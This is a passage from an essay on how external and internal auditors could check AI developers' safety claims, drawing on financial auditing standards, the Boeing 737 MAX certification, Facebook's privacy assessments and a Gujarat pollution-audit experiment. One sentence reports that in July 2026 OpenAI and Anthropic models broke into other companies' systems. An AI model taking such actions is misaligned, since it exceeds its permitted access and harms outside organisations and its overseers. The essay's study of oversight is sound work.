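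GAO found in 2013 that companies exempt from the attestation requirement had to correct their published accounts more often than others. For its 2025 report, it looked at 100 companies that made such corrections in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 (59%) that had an attestation. In a separate sample, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. GAO warns that neither sample represents all companies. Exempt companies also tend to be smaller, so some of the difference may come from their size.

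*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, a study of companies worth less than $150 million, gives more credit to management's own reports. When the smallest companies first had to report on their own controls, their risk of serious misstatements fell significantly more than at small companies that already needed an outside attestation. This suggests that requiring managers to examine and report on their controls provides much of the benefit, even if no outsider checks the report. But the companies with attestations had started earlier and may have had less left to improve. The larger fall also doesn't show that the companies without attestations ended up with more reliable accounts.

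Managers sometimes report problems themselves. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* found that in the 2021 financial year 23.7% of management reports disclosed ineffective controls, compared with 5.8% of auditors' assessments. The companies that need an auditor's opinion are generally larger and have more accountants, so the gap doesn't show that managers are stricter than auditors. The most common problem in both groups was a lack of trained accounting staff. An AI developer might similarly have weak safeguards because it has too few people to maintain them, and its managers might readily say so.

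On 19 May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, proposed exempting many more companies from attestation (Foley, *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*). About 81% of companies would need no attestation, but they account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). Managers at every public company would still have to assess their own controls (Weaver, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*).

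The proposal would therefore keep outside auditors at companies where investors have the most to lose. By the same reasoning, a small AI company might be exempted from external audit, but the largest developers would have the weakest case for an exemption.

These studies compare external auditors with management, which is a weaker check than internal audit. An internal audit team that reported to the board would probably catch some of the false reports that managers let through, leaving fewer for the external auditor to find. Auditors of AI developers also lack the detailed standards that accountants have for what counts as an effective control. The improvement from 9.3% to 5.8% is therefore good evidence that an external check adds something, but not of how much it would add at an AI developer with a strong internal audit function.

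### Boeing's employees and the regulator

Aviation offers an example of an outside authority relying too much on a company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid those on its staff, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues summarise what a US House committee found in 2020. The FAA had gradually delegated so much certification work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees doing this work felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts to keep to the schedule. An internal investigation later described "an environment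 of mistrust".

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection.

The surveys don't prove that pressure caused the crashes, and most of the employees reported none. But safety work can fail even if only a minority keep quiet, particularly if they are the ones who know about the fault. An AI developer's staff could face similar pressure shortly before a release.

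Boeing's certifiers were not strictly internal auditors, because they weren't a separate team under the board. An internal audit function with its own budget and a head whom management couldn't dismiss might have resisted the pressure better. But Wells Fargo's auditors had a reporting line to the board and still failed to test or report the bank's best-known problem.

The case is also evidence against simply trusting outsiders, since the FAA was the external check. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an overseer without enough technical expertise of its own can become a "rubber stamp" for the company's decisions. Delegation alone probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because commercial aviation in rich countries has long used delegation and has an exceptional safety record. The danger grows when the regulator delegates nearly everything and can no longer tell whether the work is good.

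### Outsiders see less and arrive late

People who favor building on internal audit reply that external auditors see less, arrive after the important decisions, and may give managers and directors false confidence. The evidence for the first two points is fairly strong.

In December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send requests to a model and read its answers, as a customer would, according to Brundage and colleagues. Access to documents doesn't fully solve this problem if the company chooses the documents. Raji and colleagues cite a study of how the accounting firm PwC monitored companies. The study found that PwC's audits had missed several major violations, and attributed this partly to managers screening the information and interviews before they reached the auditors.

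Employees may also hold back. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, worries about confidentiality agreements, and the money staff stand to make from a successful launch. A company's lawyers might prefer silence as well, because a record that the company knew about a danger could help someone sue it. Internal auditors face much the same difficulty, since a colleague who fears retaliation may not trust anyone on the company's payroll. But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers.

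Timing is a clear weakness of a yearly audit. Major releases come only about 110 days apart, so the audited model may no longer be the main product when the report comes out. Brundage and colleagues accept that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, examining a new model or a serious incident when it happens, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. Under their proposal, a certificate would lapse if the facts behind it changed. The Illinois law requires none of this, so its auditors could publish a correct report about safeguards that the developer has since replaced.

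Companies can also prepare for a scheduled visit. A study of 205 English hospitals, which Raji and colleagues cite, found that patients rated them as cleaner during inspection periods. If the developer in the running example knew the auditor was coming in March, it could borrow staff from other teams in February and clear its backlog of human reviews. An internal auditor who could check the backlog in any week would be harder to fool.

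There is much less evidence that external audits make managers and boards complacent. Homewood and colleagues warn that a mistaken clean review would create a false sense of security, but they give no example. They also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Ge and colleagues estimated that American companies with attestation made fewer false reports, whereas one would expect more if attestation made managers careless about their own checks.

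The false reports that remained are still a reason for caution, because a mistaken conclusion does more damage when an auditor has endorsed it. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance about the accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose stating the assurance level, the exclusions and the conditions on every report. A director who read that an audit was at AAL-1 would know that the auditor had mostly relied on the company's own statements, and could ask internal audit to examine what the auditor had not verified.

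## The case for external auditors using internal audit's work

Directors can ask internal audit to examine what an external auditor accepted without checking. In finance, external auditors also use internal audit's tests as evidence for their own opinions, and external auditors of AI developers could do the same.

Having external auditors use internal audit's work is a middle position, meant to combine internal audit's year-round access with the credibility of an outsider's conclusion. If external auditors use internal audit's tests, engineers answer fewer questions twice, and the external auditors have more time for the hardest problems. The risk is that they end up merely endorsing the company's assessment of itself.

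### The steps in a financial audit

Many countries base their auditing rules on international standards. The international standard on using internal audit's work is *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a similar standard, AS 2605, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects these auditors' work. Most of the text of AS 2605 dates from 1991 and also appears in an older version, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*.

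Neither standard requires an external auditor to use internal audit's work. An auditor who wants to use it must first evaluate the internal team. Under ISA 610, the team must be objective, competent and systematic, and strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another. A team of skilled engineers would fail if it had no protection from the managers it audits, and an independent team would fail if it didn't understand language models. If the team fails, the external auditor may not use any of its work.

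To judge objectivity, the external auditor looks at the safeguards that make internal auditors independent of management, and checks whether anyone restricts what they may tell the external auditor. Under the American standard, the external auditor also checks whether internal auditors examine departments they are about to join. An internal auditor who was moving to a developer's research team might audit it too leniently. Evidence of competence includes staffing, training and experience. A systematic team has written procedures, keeps good records and has someone review its work.

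These conditions separate internal audit from other checks inside a company. The IAASB treats checks by staff with operational duties as controls, which the external auditor must test, rather than as audit work the auditor can use. The compliance team's monthly checks in the running example would probably count as controls. A developer without an internal audit function therefore has no internal audit work for its external auditor to use, though a team with another name could qualify if it met the conditions.

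The IIA thinks external auditors' judgements of internal audit under AS 2605 are too subjective. It wants external auditors to check that the internal audit team has passed the independent assessment that the IIA's standards require every five years. This would make decisions more consistent, but the assessment could be several years old, and it would cover the team as a whole rather than the particular tests the external auditor wants to use.

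The external auditor must then decide which work to use. The more judgement a test takes, and the higher the risk of a serious error, the more the external auditor must do itself. Internal audit can test whether controls work or trace transactions through a computer system. The external auditor still decides where the risks lie, whether there has been enough testing and whether large estimates are reasonable. The PCAOB gives additions to a company's buildings and equipment as an example of a low-risk item for which internal audit's tests may be enough. For high-risk items, the external auditor must do some tests of its own.

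ISA 610 uses unpaid invoices to illustrate the boundary. An internal auditor can check how old each invoice is, but the external auditor should judge how much of the money will never be paid. At the developer in the running example, comparing the time of an alert with the time of its human review is like checking the age of an invoice. Assessing whether the reviewer made the right decision about a suspicious conversation takes much more judgement, so the external auditor should test that itself.

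The external auditor must also check the quality of the work it uses. It reads internal audit's reports, discusses the work with the team and repeats some of the tests (the standards call this reperformance). It can re-examine the same items or, where that isn't possible, similar ones. It should concentrate on areas where internal auditors used the most judgement or the risk is highest, and doesn't have to repeat tests in every area. If its results differ from internal audit's, it has to reconsider whether it can use the work.

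The external auditor has "sole responsibility" for its opinion, even when it uses internal audit's work. Under the American standard, two independent audit firms working on the same accounts can share responsibility, but an external auditor can never share it with internal auditors. Applied to AI, this rule would partly settle who is responsible for false assurance. An external auditor that gave a clean opinion because of internal audit's mistake couldn't pass the blame to internal audit.

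External auditors can also have internal auditors carry out tests under their direction, an arrangement called direct assistance. ISA 610 requires the company to agree in writing not to interfere. The internal auditors must agree to keep certain matters confidential, and they may not make significant judgements or work on anything that internal audit reports on to management or the board. Some companies used direct assistance to reduce their audit fees, but *A brief guide to working with other providers*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, says the 2013 rules made this much less worthwhile.

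### When internal audit relies on outsiders

Internal auditors can also rely on external auditors' work. Under the IIA's standards, a chief audit executive who relies on someone else's work must document the reasons and remains responsible for internal audit's conclusions. They should consider the other party's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, qualifications, methods and evidence. If the work isn't good enough, internal auditors can retest it or start again.

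An AI developer's internal auditors could, for example, use an outside evaluator's test of how much a model helps with making biological weapons, as long as they checked that the evaluator had tested the version the company released, with the same safeguards.

The IIA suggests drawing up an assurance map, a table of the company's main risks and who checks each one. Its *Global Practice Guide* (2025) advises recording how much assurance each party provides. Such a map could show that nobody checks whether new products are connected to the monitoring system.

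It is risky for internal and external auditors to rely on each other. Internal audit might accept the list of monitored products because the external auditor raised no objection last year, when the external auditor had accepted the list only because internal audit had. Each would have a documented reason for trusting the other, but nobody would have checked the list. The map should therefore record who did each test and when, as well as who reported the result.

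### Sixty tests or three hundred

A hypothetical example can show what an external auditor gains from internal audit's tests. Suppose a developer promises that a person will review every safety alert within a day, and its systems raise 100,000 alerts a year. The external auditor picks 60 at random and finds that reviewers dealt with all of them on time.

Some reviews could still have been late, even though the sample contained none. If a share *p* of all reviews were late, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% were late, that chance would be about 4.6% for a sample of 60, so a failure rate of 5% or more would be hard to reconcile with the result. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after *n* tests with no failures.

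The auditor's own 60 tests found no late reviews, which gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the rate of late reviews. That would allow up to 5,000 a year. Internal audit has separately tested 240 randomly chosen alerts and also found no failures. Together, the 300 tests lower the bound to 1%, or 1,000 late reviews a year. If the auditor considered anything above 2% a material deviation from the promise, it would need the combined figure to conclude that the developer had complied.

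Before using the combined figure, the external auditor must find out whether internal audit's tests were sound. It checks that internal audit sampled at random from the complete list of alerts for the same period, then picks 30 of the 240 tests and repeats them from the raw logs. The table shows which figure the auditor could report.

| What the external auditor does and finds | Tests it counts | Upper bound on late reviews |
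|---|---|---|
| Ignores internal audit's tests | Its own 60, no failures | 5% |
| Repeats 30 and confirms them all, but doesn't rely on the rest | 90, no failures | 3.3% |
| Repeats 30, confirms them all and accepts the other 210 | 300, no failures | 1% |
| Repeats 30 and finds that internal audit missed a late review | 90, one failure | About 5.2% |

In the last case, internal audit may have counted an alert as reviewed when software had closed it automatically. The other 210 tests could contain the same mistake, so the external auditor can't use them. It also can't go back to its first 60 tests and report 5%, because it now knows of a failure. It would have to find out how many alerts the software had closed and probably test many more.

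Even if all 30 repeated tests confirm internal audit's results, the 1% figure still depends partly on trust. If internal audit got 24 of its 240 tests wrong, the auditor would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error. If it got only five wrong, the chance would be about half. Five hidden failures among the 300 tests would raise the upper bound from 1% to 3.5%. Repeating tests will probably expose a careless team but can miss a few errors, so the auditor also has to judge the team's objectivity and competence. A report that uses the 1% figure should explain that only internal audit ran 210 of the 300 tests.

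Running more of these tests would not reveal the unmonitored coding tool, because it raises no alerts to sample. The auditor would need to test separately whether the monitoring covered every product.

### Savings in fees and time

Financial auditors have long used internal audit's work, and researchers have measured some of the effects. In experiments and surveys, help from internal audit tends to lower the external auditor's fee, but by 2011 most studies of the fees companies actually paid had found no effect or higher fees. Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2011), in *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research*, tried to explain the conflict with more detailed data on what internal auditors had done. They found lower fees where internal auditors directly assisted the external auditor, but not where the external auditor relied on work they had already done.

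Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss (2014), in *The Impact of Internal Audit Function Quality and Contribution on Audit Delay*, studied how long audits took, using 292 yearly observations of companies from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's internal control requirements took effect. External auditors finished four days sooner when internal audit had independently done relevant work. High-quality internal audit teams tended to contribute in this way, while low-quality ones provided direct assistance.

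Together, the two studies suggest that lower fees come mainly from the kind of help that weaker internal audit teams give. A company that set up internal audit to save on external fees might end up with cheap assistants for its external auditor instead of a strong internal team.

Other studies disagree about how much work reliance saves. *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* used working papers from one of the Big Four accounting firms. When auditors relied heavily on internal audit, they did more of their work before the end of the year, but not significantly less work overall. In a survey by Silva, Inácio and Vieira, 149 Spanish auditors reported that using internal audit reduced their hours and tests and improved the audit, but didn't lower the fee. The 131 Portuguese auditors saw no important effect on tests, quality or fees. *External auditors' reliance on the internal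 audit functions and audit fees* (Albawwat, 2022) found that reliance affected fees only indirectly, through the hours external auditors worked.

These studies measured fees, delays and auditors' hours, but not how much time the people being audited saved when external auditors relied on internal audit's work. That time probably matters more to a large AI developer than the fee.

### When auditors trust internal work too much

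It matters more whether reliance makes external audits better or worse, but there is little evidence on this. *A Summary of Research on External Auditor Reliance* (Bame-Aldred, Brandon and colleagues, 2013) found very little research on how reliance affects the quality of the external audit, and found that researchers knew little about how external auditors judged internal audit's quality in practice. Much of the newer work still measures auditors' decisions and fees rather than the errors they miss.

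Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned the practice, some companies hired their external auditor to do their internal audit as well. *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2012) found that these companies had a lower risk of misleading accounts than those that kept internal audit in-house or outsourced it to another firm. The paper's explanation is that the external auditor learned more about the company by also doing its internal audit.

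This is an association, and the companies may have differed in other ways. The arrangement also goes further than reliance, because the same firm does both jobs and may have to judge its own work. But the result is a reason not to keep internal and external auditors completely apart. They can share what they know about the company without working for the same firm.

Between 2011 and 2013, PCAOB inspectors examined 823 audits by the American firms in the six largest audit networks and found deficiencies in 333, according to *Protecting Investors through a Coordinated System of Audit and Audit Oversight*, a 2015 speech by PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel. Only 16 had deficiencies in how the auditor had used internal audit's work. Typically, the auditor hadn't tested the work, had relied on it too much in a high-risk area, or hadn't responded properly to what internal audit had found.

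The 2% rate is reassuring but hard to interpret, because the figures don't show how many of the 823 auditors relied on internal audit. Franzel also worried about the opposite problem. She had heard of external auditors who avoided using internal audit's work at any level of risk, so that inspectors couldn't criticise them for it. Auditors of AI developers might do the same if they feared losing their licences, and spend scarce time repeating simple tests.

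Experiments suggest that external auditors notice some threats to internal auditors' objectivity. At over half of companies with internal audit, people join the team partly to prepare for a job in management. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found that external auditors charged such companies more and, in an experiment, saw these internal auditors as less objective but equally competent. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2016) found higher external audit fees where internal auditors' pay depended on company performance, particularly when that pay came as shares or share options. In an experiment by Brandon (2010), 89 experienced auditors rated an outsourced internal auditor as less objective when it also sold the company other services.

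External auditors seem worse at noticing when their own involvement affects their judgement. In *External Auditors' Involvement in the Internal Audit Function's Work Plan*, Pike, Chui and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment with 107 experienced auditors. Those who had helped develop internal audit's plan thought the team more objective, proposed smaller budgets for their own work and planned to repeat fewer tests. Even after learning of a problem that effective controls should have prevented, they relied on internal audit more than the other auditors did. The paper interprets this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first judgement.

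It is normal for external auditors to have some involvement in planning internal audit's work. In *External Auditor's Reliance Decision on the Internal Audit Function* (Chui, Pike and Martin, 2024), one external auditor describes coaching internal auditors on what to test and how to improve their work. Another found a large company's internal audit work "riddled with errors" and avoided using it where possible. Coaching can make internal audit's tests more useful, but the external auditor then relies on tests it helped design. At an AI developer, both teams might share a mistaken idea of how people try to get around the safeguards.

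Brody, Haynes and White (2015) argue more broadly that American external auditors became more objective after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but internal auditors did not, so an external auditor who relies on internal audit may adopt its biases. Their paper is a commentary on earlier research rather than a new test, and the size of the effect is unknown. Their argument still supports the rule that external auditors should make the important judgements themselves.

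### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments show the risk of outsiders relying on a company's own account. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their information. A settlement that became final in August 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

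PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the developer of a quiz app had passed data on the app's users and their friends to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2018 Facebook said that Cambridge Analytica might have received data on up to 87 million people.

Critics, including the lawyer Megan Gray, said that assessments under FTC orders relied too much on management's assertions. A company's managers described its privacy programme and asserted that it was effective, and the assessor judged the programme largely against their description. PwC also ran its own tests, but the public copies of its reports were so heavily redacted that outsiders couldn't tell how thorough the tests were.

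In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The new order requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not rely primarily on management's assertions. The assessor must also report to a privacy committee of the board every quarter.

The PwC case is weaker evidence against using internal audit's work, because the critics were complaining about management. Under ISA 610, an external auditor has to test management's claims and controls, and may use an internal team's work only if the team is objective, competent and systematic. If PwC had followed similar rules, it would have had to do more of its own testing or find a qualified internal team.

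That might still not have been enough, because an assessor could test every control on Facebook's list and find that each one worked, even if none of them tracked what app developers did with the data they received. The developer in the running example has the same problem with its coding tool. An outsider therefore has to decide for itself what the controls should cover, regardless of whether its information comes from managers or internal auditors.

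### Dividing the work

The standards and the evidence point to a division of labour that an AI developer and its auditors could adopt. In the running example, it might look like this:

| Question | Internal audit | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Does monitoring cover every product?** | Compares new releases with the monitoring system each month | Builds its own product list from release and billing records |
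| **Do humans review alerts within a day?** | Tests 240 alerts over the year | Tests 60 others and repeats 30 of internal audit's tests |
| **Do reviewers make the right decisions?** | Tests this for its report to the board | Runs its own tests and reaches its own view |
| **Is a day fast enough?** | Can challenge management's reasons | Judges for itself, if the audit covers adequacy |
| **Has the company fixed earlier problems?** | Tracks every repair | Retests the most serious ones |

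The two teams should plan together at the start of the year and agree on what counts as a late review, which period the samples cover and what records to keep. Otherwise they won't be able to combine their results. But the external auditor should keep some tests secret so that staff can't prepare for them, and ISA 610 doesn't let internal auditors choose those tests. Given the experiment on anchoring, someone who took no part in the joint planning should probably choose which tests to repeat.

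Each team should then write its own report. The external auditor should tell the board how it plans to use internal audit's work, as ISA 610 requires, so that directors can object if it would rely on that work too much. Internal audit should report to the board even on subjects that the external auditor also covers, because directors learn more from two conclusions than from one that both teams have negotiated. If internal audit later finds a significant error in its report, the IIA's standards require it to send a correction to everyone who received the original, which should include any external auditor who relied on it.

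Internal audit can track fixes by recording what management has promised for each problem, who is in charge and when the work is due, then checking the result. Suppose the developer promises to hire ten more reviewers by March to clear its three-week backlog, but has hired only two by June. Under the IIA's standards, the chief audit executive may treat this delay as a decision by management to accept too much risk. The chief audit executive first talks to the manager in charge, then to senior management, and takes the matter to the board if they don't resolve it.

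The external auditor should retest serious problems before it accepts that the company has fixed them. A new hiring plan or an updated policy isn't enough. In this case, it could draw a fresh sample of alerts from the weeks after the company said it had cleared the backlog.

Sometimes the two teams will disagree. Internal audit might conclude that reviews are on time, while the external auditor thinks many are late. They should first compare their evidence, since one may have measured the time until a reviewer opened an alert and the other the time until the reviewer made a decision. If that doesn't settle it, the external auditor should stop relying on internal audit's disputed tests and do more of its own.

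If the internal and external auditors still disagree, each should be able to put its case directly to the board, without management editing it. A committee like the one in the White House accord could hear them. If the law didn't give the external auditor this right, the developer would have to write it into the auditor's contract. The directors can then decide what the company should do about its reviews, but they shouldn't be able to change the external auditor's opinion, even if they find internal audit more convincing.

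## Who should choose, pay and license the external auditor

Even if directors can't change an external auditor's opinion, the auditor may soften it to keep the client. An external audit can correct or replace an internal one only if the auditor is more independent than the company's own staff. The auditor's independence depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss it. The main proposals for AI developers differ on these points.

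| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's choice** | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| **Licensed verifiers** | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer | The developer by switching, the government by revoking the licence |
| **Pooled funding** | An independent fund | The developers together, through the fund | The fund |
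| **Government review** | Congress, by naming an agency | Taxpayers | Congress, by changing the law |

### An auditor the company picks

The White House accord and the Illinois law both let the developer choose its external auditor. Audits can start sooner this way because nobody has to set up an agency or a fund first. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic is paying for this itself because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

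Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The accord does not prohibit such deals. An evaluator with such a deal could lose much more than the evaluation fee by publishing an unwelcome report.

Developers also have power over evaluators they don't pay. METR said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies, apart from some free use of their products. But it acknowledged that this free use, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but got four. According to the voluntary reporting standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.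 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

### Competing verifiers with a licence

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments should set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Fathom has promoted a version in which developers opt in and get some protection from lawsuits in return. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, requires the largest developers to have a licensed verifier.

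Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. California's governor signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for verifiers and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, and Hadfield argue for such a market in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They start from July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic discovered its cases only when it reviewed its records months later, and no outside institution could have made it publish them. Developers hold most of the expertise in frontier AI safety, and Freedman and Hadfield expect steady demand for verification to draw some of it out. Engineers, security researchers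 and auditors could then make a career of checking AI companies.

Hadfield and Freedman also argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that the government doesn't have the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements, and that companies lack the legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their plan, the government would set the acceptable outcome, and competing verifiers would work out how to measure it and improve their methods as the technology changed.

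### Scholl's objection and the credit rating agencies

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl thinks that competition would push verifiers toward doing only the government's minimum. A verifier that did more would be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so developers would go elsewhere.

Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

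By early 2007, rating these complex securities reportedly brought in 53% of the revenue of Moody's, one of the three biggest agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. The report is more cautious than Scholl about the cause, and lists banks' shopping for favourable ratings as a possible contributor.

Customers might not correct the problem either. Someone buying a building wants it to meet a strict fire code, but a business buying AI might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because it wants more features and other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Scholl also doubts that penalties would be big enough. An accounting firm that audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, was fined only $745,000, and governments have avoided closing large accounting firms because so few are left.

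Fathom would address such worries by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence. Hadfield and Freedman would allow this on several of the same grounds as the FRONTIER Act. Fathom praises the bill for also holding verifiers accountable for what happens in practice. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators would depend on the developers for revenue and might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

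The U.S. Code also lets the SEC suspend a rating agency for up to 12 months or revoke its registration. Congress created this registration system only in 2006, near the end of the lending boom, so the crisis is not a fair test of it. But the power may be hard to use against a big agency, because the three largest still earned 91% of the industry's revenue as of March 2024. If the United States had only four AI verifiers, revoking one licence could leave two developers without the verifier the law required. A government would probably find it easier to fine a verifier or ban it from taking new clients.

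Penalties might come sooner in AI than they did in finance. Mortgages took years to default, but a break-in like those of July can expose a bad verification within months, if someone reports it. But a verifier might also miss a danger that shows up only when it causes a catastrophe, and losing its licence would then come too late.

Fathom has partly conceded the point about competition. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. A developer that volunteers wants a certificate that others will believe, but one that is forced to get a certificate may not care whether it is credible. The FRONTIER Act would create a competitive market for compulsory verification.

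An AI Frontiers essay raises the same concern as Scholl about who picks the verifier, and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would want an honest assessment because their own capital would be at risk. Freedman and Hadfield think verification has to come first, because insurers can't price catastrophic risk without a verifier's findings. An insurer could hire the verifier itself, so that whoever makes the choice loses money if the verifier is wrong. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any insurer can pay.

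### A common fund

Another way to stop developers from shopping for auditors is to have someone else hire them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $19 billion a year would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditor. Six such companies would together contribute $60 million to $300 million a year.

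An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, set which methods they may use, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie also want rules on other ties between assessors and developers, because an assessor who once worked for a developer may still own its shares, and one who hopes to work there may judge it leniently.

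The plan would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked its assessor's report could stop paying. A legal duty to contribute would solve this. The fund would also be the only large buyer of assessments, and an assessor that fell out with it would have few other clients, so it matters a lot who sits on the fund's board.

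### Review by a government agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to examine the most powerful models itself. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government. Gottheimer responded that "while this process can't be bureaucratic, it shouldn't be optional" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He thinks some developers will cooperate without a law, but the country can't count on all of them to.

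He said in November that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Clearances matter because the people who know most about how states attack computer networks or build weapons often can't share what they know with a private firm.

Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's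 recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

The deadline makes the review only as strong as the agency's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized another proposal with a similar deadline for the same reason. But it also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

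The federal government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a $15 million budget, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers too small to assess models systematically. An earlier draft of the legislation that became the FRONTIER Act would have raised the budget to $100 million a year, which the Cato Institute thought would be much more than enough.

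A government reviewer doesn't need to please a client, but it answers to an administration that may want to win a technological race with China, buy the developer's models for its army and keep the stock market up. And the NSA would only evaluate models, not audit the company.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* suggests requiring a government licence for each frontier model, conditional on an audit by an approved independent auditor.

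### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Starting in 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

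Almost everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (under $500 at the time) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The researchers changed four things for the rest:

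- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

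Near the end, the colleges also took readings at factories under the usual system so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which make a factory look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

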